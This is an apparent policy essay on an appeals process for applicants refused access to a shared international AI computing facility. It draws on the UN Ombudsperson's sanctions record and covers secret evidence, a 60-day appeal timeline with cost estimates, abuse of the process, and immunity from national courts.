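In December 2009, fifteen months after Kadi's first victory, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from its sanctions list. In Yassine Chekkouri's case, the Ombudsperson spent six months collecting information from governments and another four in dialogue with him, then sent the committee a report with a recommendation. The committee removed him from the list on 23 August 2024, fourteen months after the case began, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*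 (2024). Another petitioner was refused after just over thirteen months. Both received far more information than Kadi had, including a redacted copy of the full report.

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, and 105 had reached a decision. The committee granted 72 and refused 33, a success rate of 69%, according to the United Nations' *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). This rate doesn't show what share of the whole list was wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to petition, and the Ombudsperson suspected that many listed people had never heard of the office. Petitions are also judged on whether the listing is justified today, so some petitioners may have won because they had changed since they were listed.

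As of early 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation, although it has the power to (United Nations). The voting rule probably helps explain this. When the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides otherwise or a member takes the case to the Security Council. A single government therefore can't keep someone listed just by objecting in the committee, whereas a single department can block removal from the Entity List.

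The Ombudsperson's office is less secure than its record suggests. Its mandate expires in June 2027 unless the Security Council renews it (Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*). In 2024 Richard Malanjum, then Ombudsperson, complained that the office still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat. In one case he missed the deadline for interviewing a petitioner because there was no money for the trip, and the committee had to allow two more months. When he resigned in March 2025, he had just accepted a petitioner's case and had to explain to the petitioner how his departure would affect it. A facility should fund its appeals panel years in advance and appoint deputies from the start.

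### Evidence the applicant can't see

Suppose a veterinary institute wants to train a model of poultry diseases. A member government tells the board that the institute's deputy director passes results to a weapons laboratory. The information comes from an informant who could be killed if the institute identified them.

The facility could give the institute a gist, meaning a summary with the identifying details removed. The gist would have to be specific enough to answer. If it read "We believe a senior manager worked with a military laboratory in 2024", the institute might reply that he gave two public lectures there, but "We have security concerns" would be too vague to be useful. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009, in a case about British terrorism suspects, that a detained person must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions to the lawyers acting for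 him. In some cases even that minimum would expose the informant.

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who reads the secret file and argues the applicant's side in a closed hearing. Britain has used them since the late 1990s, at first in deportation cases. The advocate can challenge weak sources and contradictions, but normally can't discuss the case freely with the applicant after reading the file. For example, if the file alleges that the applicant's deputy director attended a meeting in a month when the director was in hospital, the advocate may never find out. It is also unclear who would grant the advocate's security clearance in a facility shared by rival states. Neither American nor Chinese agencies would show a file to a lawyer picked by the other's government.

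Alternatively, one trusted reviewer could read the whole file while the applicant and her lawyers read none of it. The Ombudsperson works largely this way and by 2025 had arrangements for access to classified information with 22 governments and other partners. American courts can also review classified export files without the other side present. Governments find this option easiest to accept, but nobody challenges the file on the applicant's behalf. An interview makes up for some of that, because the reviewer can ask the deputy director where he was each month without revealing which month matters. Malanjum considered in-person interviews critical to judging a petitioner's credibility.

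| Method | What the applicant learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gist | The outline of the allegation | Too vague to answer, or detailed enough to expose the source |
| Special advocate | Little beyond the gist | Can't ask the applicant about what is in the file |
| Reviewer who alone sees the file | Little beyond the questions asked | Nobody argues the other side |

I think every applicant should get a summary of the reasons for refusal that is detailed enough for a specific reply, and a reviewer from a third state should read the file and interview the people it concerns. If the refusal depends mainly on secret evidence, the facility should also appoint an advocate from a standing list that all members have approved.

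As with names on national sanctions lists, the facility should ignore a government's accusation against an applicant if the government won't show its evidence even to the reviewer. The Court of Justice of the European Union similarly held in 2013 that judges must decide on the disclosed material alone if the authorities withhold the rest from them. The facility's rule will sometimes admit a dangerous applicant whom an intelligence service had correctly identified, but the board can reduce the harm by keeping the model on site. Without the rule, any government could exclude a rival's scientists by claiming to have secret evidence against them.

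Evidence that is secret because it describes a hazard is easier to handle. The applicant already knows her own project, so staff can usually explain the problem to her in a supervised room and let her take home a shorter letter.

### A path with a 60-day clock

The Ombudsperson's fourteen months would be far too long for a two-month project. A facility could finish an appeal in 60 days, counting only the days when it holds the file. The applicant could take up to 45 days to prepare the appeal, and these would not count toward the 60.

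1. By day 10, the board sends its reasons, the gist of any secret evidence and the conditions it considered.
2. By day 30, two reviewers who haven't worked on the file repeat the technical assessment. They can approve the project, with or without conditions.
3. By day 60, an independent panel of one lawyer and two scientists decides whether at least one reason has a solid factual basis and whether the board applied its published tests, including those for a commercial motive. If no reason holds up, the panel orders approval with any conditions that the evidence supports.

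Panel members should serve one fixed, non-renewable term, so that they have no reason to please the governments that appoint them. None should come from the applicant's state or from a state that supplied evidence.

If the board or the reviewers miss a deadline, the applicant can go straight to the next step. If the panel misses day 60, its chair should decide within five days.

To estimate the cost, suppose that the facility refuses 200 applications a year, half of the refused applicants ask for a re-review, and 40 go on to the panel. These numbers are guesses. The hourly rate is the €200 used earlier for project review.

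| Step | Hours per case | Cases a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 4 | 200 | €160,000 |
| Technical re-review | 16 | 100 | €320,000 |
| Independent panel | 80 | 40 | €640,000 |

The total of €1.12 million is about half what the original project review would cost. Special advocates would add €80,000 a year, assuming ten cases of 40 hours each.

During the appeal, the applicant could use up to 10²² FLOP in total. That takes about 7,000 H100 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, or roughly $17,000 at $2.50 an hour. If all 100 appellants used their full allowance, they would take up about 0.1% of a 75,000-chip site's yearly capacity.

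What applicants may run during an appeal should depend on why they were refused. An applicant whose run was too large can safely train a smaller version. A hazardous biological model could fit under the cap on run size, so a university refused over a toxicity model should be allowed to run only the uncontested parts of its work, such as cleaning data. An applicant that failed the identity check should not run anything until staff have confirmed its identity.

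Each step is also open to abuse. Staff could stop the clock repeatedly by asking for more documents, so they should get one request per step. A government could hold back its evidence until day 59, so the panel should refuse anything that arrives after day 45 unless it didn't exist earlier. If the panel accepts late evidence, it should give the applicant time to reply. A competitor might appeal against an approval to delay a rival, so only the refused applicant should have a right of appeal, though others can send evidence to the board.

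Applicants can abuse the process by filing repeatedly. The UN's office sends back repeat petitions that contain no new information, and did so with one between September 2024 and March 2025. That rule wouldn't stop an applicant who submits slightly different versions of a dangerous project to learn which details get flagged. Staff should add each version to the original file and send it to the same reviewers, who will notice the pattern. But an applicant who has changed the project to meet the board's objection is doing what the facility wants and should go to the front of the queue. To discourage appeals made only for free computing time, the facility should deduct the time a group uses during an unsuccessful appeal from its next allocation.

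An applicant who wins an appeal should be able to start within ten days. To make room, the facility should pause jobs that can wait, because holding 500 chips idle in reserve for 60 days would waste about $1.8 million. If it is too late to do the work, because the harvest is over or a doctoral contract has ended, the applicant should be able to choose between a larger allocation next year and repayment of the salaries paid during the wait. The facility should also write to the funder that it has withdrawn the refusal, since a reputation for failing a weapons review could harm a scientist more than the lost computing time.

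### Individuals, firms and states

Of the 112 petitioners to the UN Ombudsperson, 48 had no lawyer. An individual scientist appealing a refusal will often have no lawyer either, and may also need protection from her own government. The Ombudsperson keeps petitioners' names confidential during the review unless they ask otherwise, and accepts petitions only from the person concerned, not from a state. A facility should copy both rules and pay for the scientist's lawyer and translator.

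A firm usually has lawyers, but a start-up may run out of money before day 60. Because a firm can try again through a new subsidiary, staff should treat companies with the same owner as one appellant. Any firm will also worry about its trade secrets, so it should be able to withhold its code from the panel unless the dispute is about the code.

A state has ways to press its case besides an appeal. *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, a notice on a Maltese government site, reports that the Security Council voted in 2025 to take Syria's transitional president off the al-Qaida list. The Council had good diplomatic reasons for the resolution, but it would not pass one for an unknown petitioner. When a ministry appeals over its own project at the facility, it should go through the same panel as everyone else and have no vote on the panel's budget while the case is open. Disputes about what the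 charter means, such as how many chips a member is entitled to, should instead go to arbitration between states.

### If no national court can hear the case

International organisations normally have immunity from suit in national courts, and rival states sharing a facility would strongly want it to have that immunity. Without it, a court in one member state could order the facility to admit a project that a court in another had forbidden.

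The facility's immunity would hurt a refused applicant more than the UN's immunity hurt Kadi. UN sanctions take effect only when governments carry them out, so EU judges could strike down the EU regulation that applied the sanctions to him while leaving the UN's decision in place. The facility's staff can carry out a refusal themselves by not running the job, so there would be no national measure for a court to annul.

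Courts don't always accept an international organisation's immunity. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights let Germany uphold the European Space Agency's immunity against two workers, partly because they had a reasonable alternative way to bring their complaint. A facility with a fair appeals panel would thus have a better claim to immunity in Europe than one without. However, the same court upheld the UN's immunity in 2013 for peacekeepers' failure at Srebrenica, even though the victims had no alternative. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which doesn't cover many commercial activities. A facility that sold computing time could be sued there unless its treaty and American law gave it broader immunity.

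The EU's courts can review EuroHPC JU's decisions because it is an EU body, but a worldwide pool has no such court. The charter could let an applicant challenge the panel's decision before an outside arbitrator for serious unfairness, such as a panel member's hidden interest, and require the facility to follow the ruling. Many international organisations already let an outside tribunal, run by the International Labour Organization, decide complaints by their staff. Governments might agree more readily to an arbitrator who can order a new hearing but can't approve a project.
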